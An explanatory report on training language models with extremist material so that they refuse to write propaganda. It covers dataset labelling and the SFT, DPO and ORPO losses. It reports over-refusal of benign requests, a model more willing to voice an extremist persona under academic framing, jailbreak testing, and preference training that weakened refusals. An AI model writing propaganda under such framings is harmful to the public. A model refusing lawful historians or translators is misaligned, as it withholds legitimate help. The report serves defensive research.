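# Training language models on extremist content to strengthen refusals, and the limits of this defence

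## What the defence is and why it has been proposed

Refusal training on extremist content is a proposed safeguard for AI chat models. A developer gathers terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), meaning material that promotes, justifies or assists terrorism or ideologically motivated violence. The developer then labels this material and uses it to train a language model to refuse to write propaganda. Social media companies have used machine learning for years to find and remove posts containing such material, but using it to train refusals is a newer idea.

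An industry body put the measure on a public list in December 2025. Few researchers have directly tested whether it works.

### How a model comes to write propaganda, and to decline

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers turn one into a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over billions of words, many of them from the internet, and after each prediction they adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The training objective doesn't distinguish a charity's leaflet from an armed group's. Engler (2023), in *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism*, points out that a model trained this way can produce almost any genre, including propaganda, and that its fluency is not evidence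 of understanding.

Developers filter the pretraining text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), describes classifiers that help reduce the use of harmful material. But filtering probably cannot remove a model's ability to write propaganda, because speeches, sermons, advertisements and news reports about armed groups together contain most of the elements of a propaganda text, even if the training data contains no propaganda.

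The second stage is fine-tuning, which companies also call post-training, where the developer continues training the model on a far smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and machine-written text, followed by fine-tuning towards the values in a written constitution. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives some idea of the model's underlying abilities. In a simulated influence campaign, this version scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and scores on the test seem to have hit their ceiling.

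A refusal is a response in which the model declines the harmful part of a request, though it may still help with the rest. In Anthropic's tests on influence operations, for example, the model helped with ordinary campaign messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule and backfilled account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent voices. OpenAI calls its own approach to training against disallowed content "safe-completions".

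A refusal is a continuation of the text like any other, except that fine-tuning has made it highly probable in certain contexts. In other contexts it may be less probable. Engler cites a widely circulated screenshot of an early failure in which ChatGPT endorsed National Socialism.

### The proposal and where it came from

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a tech-led nonprofit founded in 2017, with more than 35 member companies. In December 2025 its Artificial Intelligence Working Group published a report, GIFCT (2025), with a table of measures against terrorist misuse of AI. The measures to take before launch include red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), safety-by-design, "harm refusal layers" and "Fine-tuning of models based on TVE [terrorist and violent extremist] datasets".

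The working group's published proposal consists of that one line. The group does not specify what the datasets should contain, what the model should learn to answer, or how a developer would know whether the training had worked. It cites no supporting study. The two examples in the same column, a MITRE framework of attack techniques and a security framework for AI agents, do not illustrate this proposal. The caption describes the table as a map of "current and future" strategies, so the entry does not establish that any developer already trains models this way.

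The limitations in the table apply to the whole column. Red-teaming quality varies drastically, the work can be expensive, and it "requires complex and sensitive datasets". The need for such datasets must affect fine-tuning most, since fine-tuning consists of little besides training on them. In the surrounding text, the group concedes that there is still limited evidence on whether developers use existing measures enough or too much. It adds that mitigation can rarely prevent determined misuse, and that models without safeguards still pose a risk whatever more careful developers do.

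The part on GIFCT's own role does not fill the gap. GIFCT plans a knowledge hub for its members, with shared scenarios for testing models and an initial dataset tagged according to its Incident Response Framework (its procedure for attacks that have an online side). The hub is for tracking threats and exchanging intelligence, and the group does not suggest training a model on its contents. GIFCT's research agenda covers public perceptions of harmful content, the effects of AI-made extremist narratives and how people interact with AI, but does not include a trial of fine-tuning. GIFCT also attributes its working groups' reports to independent experts and does not necessarily share their views. The line in the table is best read as a sign of what practitioners think is worth trying.

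Fine-tuning on extremist data marks a change of approach, if a quiet one. Engler's 2023 paper, written for an earlier GIFCT working group, described general training methods. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The other was a variant in which an AI system does the comparing. Both teach broad rules of conduct, with extremism as one case among many. Engler reports that such methods measurably improve a model's resistance to hostile prompts but gives no figure for extremist ones. *Artificial Intelligence*, a GIFCT policy brief published in April 2025 (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), gives prompt filters and guardrails that respond to earlier prompts as examples of what AI providers do, with red-teaming to find the gaps. Fine-tuning on extremist data is not among the examples. Gilmour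 then co-wrote the December report that includes it.

None of these papers explains why general training would fall short, but together they suggest some reasons. Extremist text makes up a small share of what people write, so a general training set will contain little of it; Engler makes this point about automatic detection. The working group describes coded messages that extremists design to evade moderators, and rapid translation into other languages. Saltman and Gilmour add that some violent extremist groups appear on no government's list. A model that has learned to decline crude incitement may well miss a coded slogan from a small movement, and labelled examples might correct that. This is a reasonable hope, but the GIFCT papers offer no evidence that it works in practice.

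### What developers disclose

The largest AI companies disclose testing in their system cards, but not training on extremist datasets, although the cards would be the natural place to report it.

In its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports an extremism score, which is the share of responses free of disallowed output. OpenAI ran the test with the product's outer safeguards off, on conversations it chose because its earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 and the smaller Luna 0.925, against 0.943 for the model they replaced. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. It doesn't give the size of the test set beside the scores, but they would be consistent with a set of only 53 conversations, in which case Sol gave two more bad answers than its predecessor. On requests that combine text with an image, Sol scored 0.950 and Luna 0.930.

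Anthropic's card of September 2026 also covers a test area for violent extremism, which uses long conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before a conversation), Mythos 5.1 did worse in this area than Mythos 5. Anthropic's reviewers found it slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the request had an academic or historical framing. For single requests, Anthropic publishes one overall rate across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model avoided facilitating harm in 94.67% of cases without a system prompt and in 99.53% on the claude.ai website, which has one. That gain of almost five points came from instructions, with no further training, which is a reason to be careful about crediting a product's good behaviour to any particular dataset.

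Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their training data and process in general terms, and neither names an extremist dataset. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI discloses additional safety data for teenage users, meant to prevent romantic roleplay and age-restricted challenges among other things, but its description of data and training has no comparable sentence on extremism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It describes training the model to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that aim to get round its refusals, using training data generated with attacker models. The accompanying test uses a fixed set of attacks spanning biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. However, machine-generated attacks are a different resource from a labelled collection of material that extremists have published.

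In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) compared the three leading laboratories and found the same unevenness in testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a benchmark category and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists it as a red-teaming scenario, while Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in those cards. None of the three companies treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct area in its framework for severe risks, although OpenAI mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons. Heath argues for more attention to the subject and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic as a red-teamer.

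Even if a system card does not mention training on extremist texts, the developer could have fine-tuned the model on thousands of them and covered this with the same general paragraph about safety. But outsiders cannot learn from such a card whether the training helps, because it gives test scores only for the finished model, not for the same model without that training.

### Different uses of the same material

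A developer with a labelled recruitment message can use it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on requests paired with the responses it should give. The developer writes a request that the message would have satisfied and pairs it with a refusal. The developer can also use preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same request. The recruitment message, or an imitation of it, can be the rejected response, and a safe answer the preferred one. This report covers these two methods, both of which change the parameters of the model that generates the text.

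The developer could also use the message to train a detector, a separate model that labels text as extremist or not. Saltman and Gilmour describe such classifiers on social media platforms, and AI companies place similar filters before or after a chat model. Because a filter is separate from the chat model, it is easy to update, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the filter. Refusals trained into the parameters are at least included in the download. For this defence, detectors are useful mainly for sorting the training material and scoring the results.

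The working group's single line does not specify which of these the group means. Its table lists "TVE-specific detection tools" and prompt filtering in other columns, so the group most likely meant the chat model itself.

The effect of training on extremist material depends on the response the model is trained to give. Engler reports that Gab, a forum popular with white supremacists, and 8kun, the home of the QAnon conspiracy movement, announced their own AI models, which observers expected to learn directly from users' posts. Engler predicted that such models would readily produce racist and antisemitic text, and researchers who fine-tuned a model on extremist manifestos in 2019 had already obtained extremist text from it. The defence could use much the same documents as those projects, but it trains the model to refuse to continue the text. A mistake in labelling or formatting can teach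 the model the wrong response.

### Four tests for the defence

To show that the training reduces harmful outputs, a developer must give the model the same requests before and after training and have the same judge score both sets of answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for harmful content that the model fulfils.

The defence also has to cover requests unlike those in the training data, such as requests that involve another ideology, another language, or a slogan coined after the data was annotated. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data, and tests on extremist material likewise need prompts from a source that was not used in training. Developers have reason to worry about this, since Heath recounts that public audits of chatbots have found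 safeguards failing at meaningful rates.

The defence must leave lawful use largely unaffected. Historians, journalists, content moderators and translators all have good reasons to ask about extremist texts, and their requests can closely resemble harmful ones. Even evaluations can score such requests wrongly. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 in the hate category to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation. Refusing benign requests is called over-refusal. On claude.ai, where the system prompt made Fable 5.1 safer, the model's refusal rate for benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. That increase is small, but it is an average over 16 policy areas and could hide a larger one for extremism.

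Finally, the dataset must not add to the danger. To be useful, it has to contain real or realistic propaganda, sorted and labelled, perhaps in several languages. The qualities that make it useful to a developer would also make it useful to anyone who stole it, and a model trained on it may become able to reproduce parts of it.

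## Choosing and labelling the extremist material

A developer can build the training set from published extremist propaganda, from requests for a model to write propaganda, or from a model's own imitations. Both training methods need requests, so published propaganda isn't enough by itself, and most datasets will be mixtures. Somebody has to decide whether each item counts as extremist.

### Authentic texts, requests and imitations

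Published propaganda is the most realistic option, since it contains the slogans and grievances that movements really use, but a balanced sample is hard to collect. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* (Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells) reports that no training dataset of terrorist content is publicly available, and describes how researchers have built their own. Some searched for keywords, such as the titles of Islamic State's magazines. This method misses a group's writing on other subjects, as well as "algospeak", the substitute terms that users invent to get past moderators. Other researchers collected everything from accounts that openly supported a terrorist organisation. They then had to remove all the harmless posts, and what remained could reflect the vocabulary of a single subgroup or language. GIFCT's shared database doesn't solve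 the problem, because members exchange hashes (digital fingerprints of known images, videos and PDFs), and a language model can't learn what propaganda looks like from these. Privacy law also restricts the sharing of such data.

Requests are safer to store, as most contain no finished propaganda, and they are closer to what a chat model will receive. But a developer without a popular chatbot has few real requests, so researchers tend to write their own. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) used a script to produce 3,840 requests for extremist content, one for each combination of four formats (such as a blog article), five kinds of speaker, three subjects, four aims (such as recruitment), two stated uses and eight scenarios in a fixed template. The paper's table mistakenly lists four subjects instead of three, which would make 5,120 requests.

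The set is less varied than its size suggests. Each scenario appears in 480 requests, and request lengths range only from 122 to 130, in an unstated unit. The requests contain no slang, spelling mistakes or named movements, and none develops over several messages. Combining the variables in every possible way also produces some odd cases, such as a celebrity planning an attack. Abishethvarman and colleagues filtered out benign content, so the set lacks the lawful requests that most resemble harmful ones. They concede that a template may not capture how real users write. A model trained on such requests might learn to recognise little beyond the template.

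Imitations are the cheapest way to get a large collection. Macdonald and colleagues suggest using generated items to supplement a dataset, for example where it has too little from a minority group. But models don't write propaganda quite as people do. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 for propaganda articles and used a detector to compare their rhetoric with that of human propagandists. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride). GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the human writers, while Llama 3.1 used name-calling only about a third as often. The articles were about political news, such as the Brexit negotiations, so the differences may not be the same for terrorist propaganda. Still, a collection of imitations could well be more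 strident than real extremist material, and a model trained on it might miss calmly argued texts.

Imitations also come only from models that comply with the request to write them, so they have those models' habits. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all refused the request that Jose and colleagues used. Synthetic text isn't automatically safer to hold, either. A convincing imitation is usable propaganda, and because it is new, its fingerprint won't be in any company's database.

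### Three definitions, four models

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, measured how far the choice of definition changes what a search for extremist text brings back. They were looking for material that developers had left in pretraining data, but a developer collecting authentic propaganda would face the same choices. They drew 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text, compiled for training the OLMo models. They then asked four language models whether each document met a definition of extremism. The definitions, which they adapted slightly, were these:

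- The UK government defines extremism as "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace liberal democracy, or to create, on purpose, conditions in which others can do so.
- J. M. Berger, in a 2018 book, defines it as a belief about an in-group, the people the author identifies with. The in-group's success or survival "can never be separated from the need for hostile action" against outsiders. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide.
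- Alex Schmid, in a 2013 handbook, describes political expression that the moderate mainstream does not accept, usually from the far left or far right. He lists typical traits of extremist groups, among them intolerance, hostility to democracy and pluralism, refusal to compromise and a readiness to use violence.

The UK definition comes from the government's *New definition of extremism* (2024), although Nikolaev and Mattheis date it to 2014. It is still current, and in a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Radicalism* (2026), a minister said that the government is embedding it across departments.

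A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every document the others had flagged. The table gives the number flagged out of 200,000 and, in brackets, the number GPT-4o mini confirmed. For the last column, each model received all three definitions together and could flag a document that met any of them.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
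| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the definition. Under Berger's definition, the number of documents flagged ranged from 301 to 1,356 depending on the model. Llama flagged more documents with Berger's definition alone than with all three definitions together, which a consistent classifier could not do, and GPT-4o mini rejected 79% of the documents Llama had flagged under Berger's definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Llama is unreliable for this task. They prefer Qwen 3.5 if a person or a larger model can screen the results, and Gemma with the UK or Schmid definition if not.

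The UK and Schmid definitions picked out much the same documents despite their very different wording. Gemma flagged 195 documents under the UK definition and 205 under Schmid's, with 154 flagged under both. Nikolaev and Mattheis call the two almost equivalent in practice, and think Berger's is better suited to exploration than to screening. The confirmed figures are closer together than the raw ones, but this may be partly because GPT-4o mini always applied the three definitions together, so a confirmed document in the UK column might have been confirmed under Berger's definition.

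### What the expert reader found

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. She counted a text as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted an extremist figure or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. Only ten of the 30 qualified. Nine of those were right-wing, two of which openly called for violence, and one was left-wing.

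Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news articles, four were violent or fiercely partisan without being extremist, and four she could not judge without knowing the local politics. One presented extreme ideas in a form meant for the mainstream, and the last was harmless and argued against extremism. Five of the ten texts for the UK's definition were extremist, compared with three of ten for Schmid's and two of ten for Berger's, whose set also had four texts of hate speech. Samples of ten are too small to rank the definitions, but they show that a developer still has to read the texts, since two models had agreed on all 30 and she judged only ten to be extremist.

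None of the 30 was jihadist propaganda, and only one, a news story, concerned jihadist terrorists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of terrorist organisations concentrate on it, or that the websites Dolma draws on happen to contain little of it. The sample is too small to settle this. If a quarter of the extremist texts in the corpus were jihadist, a random sample of ten would still include none about 6% of the time.

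Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their estimate as a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the models had not flagged. There were far too many to read, and a small sample would contain too few extremist texts to count. About 200 of 200,000 documents remained after both automatic stages, and 16 of the 30 texts Mattheis read were extremist or hateful. This suggests about 100 such texts in the 200,000, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about five billion documents apart from computer code, so the same rate would give 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for a tenfold overcount and arrive at "hundreds of thousands".

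This kind of lower bound allows for missed texts but not for sampling error. With only 30 texts read, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%, though a tenfold margin easily covers that range. The estimate also includes hate speech, and extremist texts alone would make up a little under two-thirds of it.

Ordinary web data contains plenty of authentic extremist material, but searching a list of suspect websites won't find most of it. The texts that Mattheis judged extremist or hateful all came from different sites, and the most openly extremist of these sites each supplied only one document to the whole sample.

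### A borderline case

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports on the Lake Party, which wants to expel everyone who lives on the far shore of a lake. The article quotes a line from the party's leaflet and then quotes the mayor, who condemns it.

Under the UK definition, the leaflet promotes an ideology that would destroy other people's rights, while the article only reports that somebody does. The government's guidance also helps to separate them, because it lists giving extremists an "uncritical platform" as a behaviour that could count as extremism, and the article includes the mayor's critical reply. Officials are also meant to look at intention first, and the guidance excludes lawful expression. The government calls this further context an essential part of the definition, but Nikolaev and Mattheis left it out of their prompt and told the models to ignore a document's source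 and author. If the newspaper had printed the leaflet without comment, a model with only those instructions would have had little basis for telling the two apart.

Berger's definition depends on whose belief is being judged. The Lake Party can't imagine success without driving out its neighbours, so the leaflet qualifies as extremist. The journalist does not share this belief, but the adapted wording covers the in-group of "the speaker" as well as the author's, so an annotator who takes the party to be the speaker will flag the whole article.

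Schmid's definition describes groups more than texts. An annotator checking the article against its list of traits will find intolerance and hostility to pluralism, even though those traits belong to the party and not to the newspaper. But the same annotator might hesitate to label the leaflet extremist, because a feud between two shores of a lake isn't obviously far left, far right or religious.

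A careful reader would not label the article extremist under any of the three definitions. The four news stories among Mattheis's 30 texts suggest that automatic labelling would not reliably do the same. One remedy is to label the quotation and the article separately and record the purpose of each. Macdonald and colleagues explain that EU law on terrorist content is already based partly on purpose, and excludes material published for journalism, education, art, research or countering terrorism.

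### Grades instead of yes or no

Abishethvarman and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with five levels of severity for a model's output:

- Level 0 is an outright refusal.
- Level 1 is ambiguous or suspicious content without a clear extremist ideology.
- Level 2 is passive sympathy, such as praise for an extremist figure.
- Level 3 is explicit propaganda, which spreads extremist ideology or justifies violence.
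- Level 4 is operational, and covers recruitment, fundraising and the planning of attacks.

They draw a line between levels 2 and 3. In their view, democratic societies protect all speech up to level 2, although level 2 may deserve monitoring as an early sign of radicalisation. They admit that people will disagree about where the line goes.

Others draw the line elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported initiative, runs a platform that alerts companies to terrorist material on their services. Its policy covers unofficial posts that express support for a listed organisation, and many of those would probably sit at level 2. A developer also has more freedom than a government here. A citizen's right to express sympathy with a cause doesn't oblige a company's chatbot to write the text, and Nikolaev and Mattheis similarly don't regard training data as equivalent to a person's own post.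 For refusal training, the line could reasonably fall below level 2, at least when the user wants a text praising an extremist rather than an explanation of why people admire him.

In XGUARD, a language model assigned the levels after seeing a few examples. Level 0 is supposed to mean a refusal, but the instructions also told the grading model to give a 0 to any lawful text unrelated to extremism, such as a summary of research on inequality. A refusal and a helpful, harmless answer therefore get the same score, so a developer can't use the scores to check whether a model refuses too much.

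### How far annotators agree

If two trained people label the same text differently, the model receives a muddled lesson. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators each mark half of the articles as propaganda, they will agree on half of them by chance, and must agree on 93% to reach a kappa of 0.86.

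Jose and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for three annotators who sorted 500 news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda, in a second round held after they had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they had trained on the guidelines but worked separately, the two pairs scored 0.62 and 0.60. A developer whose annotators never meet should expect scores closer to those of the first round, and even those came from annotators in a single research group.

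The same exercise shows that labelling a text by its source is imprecise. Half of the 500 articles came from outlets that a media-rating site had flagged for propaganda, and these were all labelled propaganda in the original dataset. After reading the articles, the annotators agreed that 346 of the 500 were not propaganda, so at least 96 of the 250 from flagged outlets had been mislabelled.

Agreement was lower for individual techniques. On 200 articles written by Llama 3.1, a version of kappa that treats near misses leniently ranged from 0.78 for appeals to fear to 0.30 for doubt (attacks on someone's credibility). Agreement between the detector and one annotator on doubt was only 0.03, and Jose and colleagues dropped that technique. Their detector could also mistake quotation for abuse. It labelled as name-calling a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper useless, and it might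 well do the same with the line the newspaper quoted from the Lake Party leaflet.

These scores are for partisan news, and extremist texts may be easier or harder to label. Nikolaev and Mattheis give no comparable figure because Mattheis was the only reader, though she went through the texts three times on different days. They kept the sample small because they found the texts long, partly incoherent and full of coded language. Labelling at scale can also harm the people who do it. Macdonald and colleagues point out that moderators who view such material every day consistently report serious mental health problems.

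### What the labels leave out

Extremist groups coin terms that sometimes only their members understand. An annotator who doesn't know a term will mark the text as harmless, and the dataset then contains a slogan labelled as acceptable speech. Labels also go out of date. Macdonald and colleagues cite the case of a town under a radical group's control. A detector may learn that the town's name signals extremism, but after the group loses the town, the name may appear mostly in texts by the group's opponents.

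Most of the evidence is in English. Dolma is an English corpus, XGUARD's template is in English, and many automatic language tools work well only in English. The four Dolma texts that Mattheis could not place came from political disputes outside Europe and the English-speaking West. Companies that lack local knowledge can make large errors. According to documents leaked from Facebook in 2021, 77% of the Arabic-language content that the company had removed for promoting terrorism was removed by mistake. Translation is only a partial solution, because some languages have no grammatical future tense and a tool designed around English may not detect a threat in one of them.

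New movements pose a different difficulty. RUSI's *Redefining Extremism* (2024), a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that a definition should change when the threat does. Britain's previous definition dated from 2011, when al-Qaeda was the main concern and Islamic State was only beginning to emerge. Lowe, in *New UK Definition of Extremism*, objects that its 2024 replacement appears to include groups that nobody would normally call extremist, and would rebuild it around four ideologies that pose a direct threat. A leaked Home Office review recommended nearly the reverse, a focus on behaviour instead of ideology, but ministers rejected this, as Middle East Eye's *Home Office ministers reject their own department's review of counter-extremism policy* reports. There is a good case for labelling training data by both ideology and behaviour. Labels such as "jihadist" and "right-wing"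 let a developer check the balance of the data, but they leave no place for a movement that fits neither. Annotators can still label such a movement's material by behaviour, because they can recognise praise for an attack or a call to join whatever the ideology.

Finally, official lists of terrorist organisations skew a dataset towards the groups on them. Lists are attractive because they settle arguments about which groups to include. Tech Against Terrorism's platform collects the official output of organisations listed by the United Nations, the European Union or any of five national governments, along with supportive unofficial material. Between November 2020 and November 2023, its specialists verified more than 49,000 web addresses, relating to just 34 terrorist entities. But according to the UK government, some Islamist and neo-Nazi groups operate lawfully in Britain. Starting from the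 lists will probably yield mostly jihadist material, while starting from English web pages may yield mostly right-wing material, as it did for Nikolaev and Mattheis. Combining the two would improve the balance, but a small, unlisted movement that publishes in Amharic or Burmese would still hardly appear.

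## Turning labelled material into a training signal

To train a model on a labelled item, a developer builds an example around it, with a request and one or two responses. Training software runs the model on the example and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities are far from the ones the developer wants. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next example. This doesn't require a large laboratory. Jose and colleagues did it on one graphics processor by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

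Researchers have tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) on propaganda. To train a model to refuse to write a recruitment leaflet for the Lake Party, the invented movement in the newspaper example, SFT needs only the request and a refusal, while DPO and ORPO also need the leaflet itself.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss adds up −log p over the tokens of the response, where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading everything before it:

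L(SFT) = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over response tokens only

Suppose a refusal has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training raises the three probabilities, and the loss falls towards zero.

The example also includes the request, but the request adds nothing to the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training on open datasets, gives each response token a weight of one and each request token a weight of zero, which practitioners call masking. The data can therefore include harmful requests without training the model to write them. The model still reads each request, because the probability of each refusal token depends on it.

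Some researchers don't mask the request. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes computing the loss on the request as well as the response. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes a separate weight for each, on the grounds that a model with no training on requests may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses may make it overfit to common patterns. These may be good reasons to remove the mask for ordinary instructions, but a request in an extremist dataset may contain a whole leaflet that the user wants translated or extended, and any weight above zero on the request would train the model to reproduce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that a loss on the prompt can cause a model to memorise prompts. Abishethvarman and colleagues describe how they padded and truncated their extremist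 training data but don't mention masking.

In multi-turn conversations, the usual loss mask excludes the user's turns and trains the model on all of the assistant's. If a user coaxes half a leaflet out of a model before it refuses, training on the whole conversation teaches the model to produce the half-leaflet as well as the refusal. The developer has to mask the turn containing the leaflet too.

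SFT also doesn't penalise the model for producing propaganda. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on only the preferred responses from a public preference dataset. The rejected responses became more probable too, and sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The effect is probably weaker for refusals, because a short refusal shares much less language with a propaganda leaflet than two chat responses to the same request share with each other. It could be considerable if the preferred response is a neutral article on the leaflet's subject.

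### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO puts the rejected response into the loss:

L(DPO) = −log σ( β [ log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, and π_ref is the probability given by a copy of the model frozen before this training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses.

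Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from reinforcement learning with human feedback, which needs a separate model to score responses and a penalty to stop the trained model from drifting too far. DPO aims for the same optimum without the scoring model. The frozen copy limits the drift implicitly, and a higher β tightens that limit (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). The copy has normally already been through SFT, so DPO tends to be a second step.

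Before training, the model and its copy are identical. Both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the leaflet, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

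But the loss depends only on how the refusal's probability changes relative to the leaflet's. If the refusal becomes half as probable and the leaflet a hundred times less probable, the loss is 0.52. This is better than the loss in the first case, even though the refusal has become less likely. The probability that the two responses lost has to go to other responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can be severe. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

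Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. They scored pairs on this similarity, and removing the highest-scoring ones prevented the damage, more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. Other measures of similarity did not identify the harmful pairs, so a developer can't count on finding them by reading. A refusal and a leaflet are probably different enough to be safe, but a neutral article and a propagandistic one on the same subject may not be. In either case the developer should track the refusal rate during training, because the loss can fall even while the model refuses less.

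A clerical error is also more dangerous in DPO than in SFT, because swapping the preferred and rejected columns trains the model to write the leaflet.

### Odds Ratio Preference Optimization

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to do both jobs in one stage and without a frozen copy. They add a second term to the SFT loss:

L(ORPO) = L(SFT) + λ × [ −log σ( log( odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ) ) ], with odds = P/(1 − P)

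P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole text, which would be vanishingly small for a long article. Using the mean puts short refusals and long leaflets on the same scale. The three-token refusal above has a whole-text probability of 0.1 but a P of about 0.46.

The second term is easy to calculate from the odds ratio r because σ(log r) equals r/(1 + r). The table shows this term for a model that favours the rejected response and for one that favours the preferred response.

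| | P, preferred | P, rejected | Odds, preferred | Odds, rejected | Odds ratio | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the rejected response | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 1.30 |
| Favours the preferred response | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 6 | 0.15 |

The developer multiplies this term by λ, and Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the term adds 0.13 to the loss in the first row and 0.015 in the second. The SFT part is much larger. Averaged over tokens, as in the version of the formula in *RainbowPO* (2024), it is −log P for the preferred response, or 1.61 in the first row and 0.92 in the second. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary SFT, and the penalty adds a mild push away from the rejected text, as Hong and colleagues intended.

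The SFT part of the loss also offers some protection against displacement, because it rises whenever the preferred response becomes less probable. This may be one reason ORPO reduced propaganda more than SFT or DPO did in Jose and colleagues' experiments, although they did not test this explanation.

### What the model should answer

All three methods need a preferred response, and the formulas work equally well with a poor one.

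A fixed disclaimer takes the least work, since the developer writes it once. Abishethvarman and colleagues made it the target wherever a model's original answer had reached level 3 or 4 on their severity scale (explicit propaganda or operational help). Where the answer had scored 0 to 2, they kept it as the target. Level 2 is sympathy for extremists, so their SFT trained models to keep expressing it. The targets were also inconsistent. Every request came from the same template and asked for extremist content, but the target depended on how severe the model's original answer had been, so two nearly identical requests could have opposite targets. This may help to explain why the training made three of the five models more compliant.

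Even a consistent disclaimer has drawbacks. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which short template refusals restored a model's refusals but substantially weakened its reasoning. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in recent research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, partly because refusal training can be shallow and brittle.

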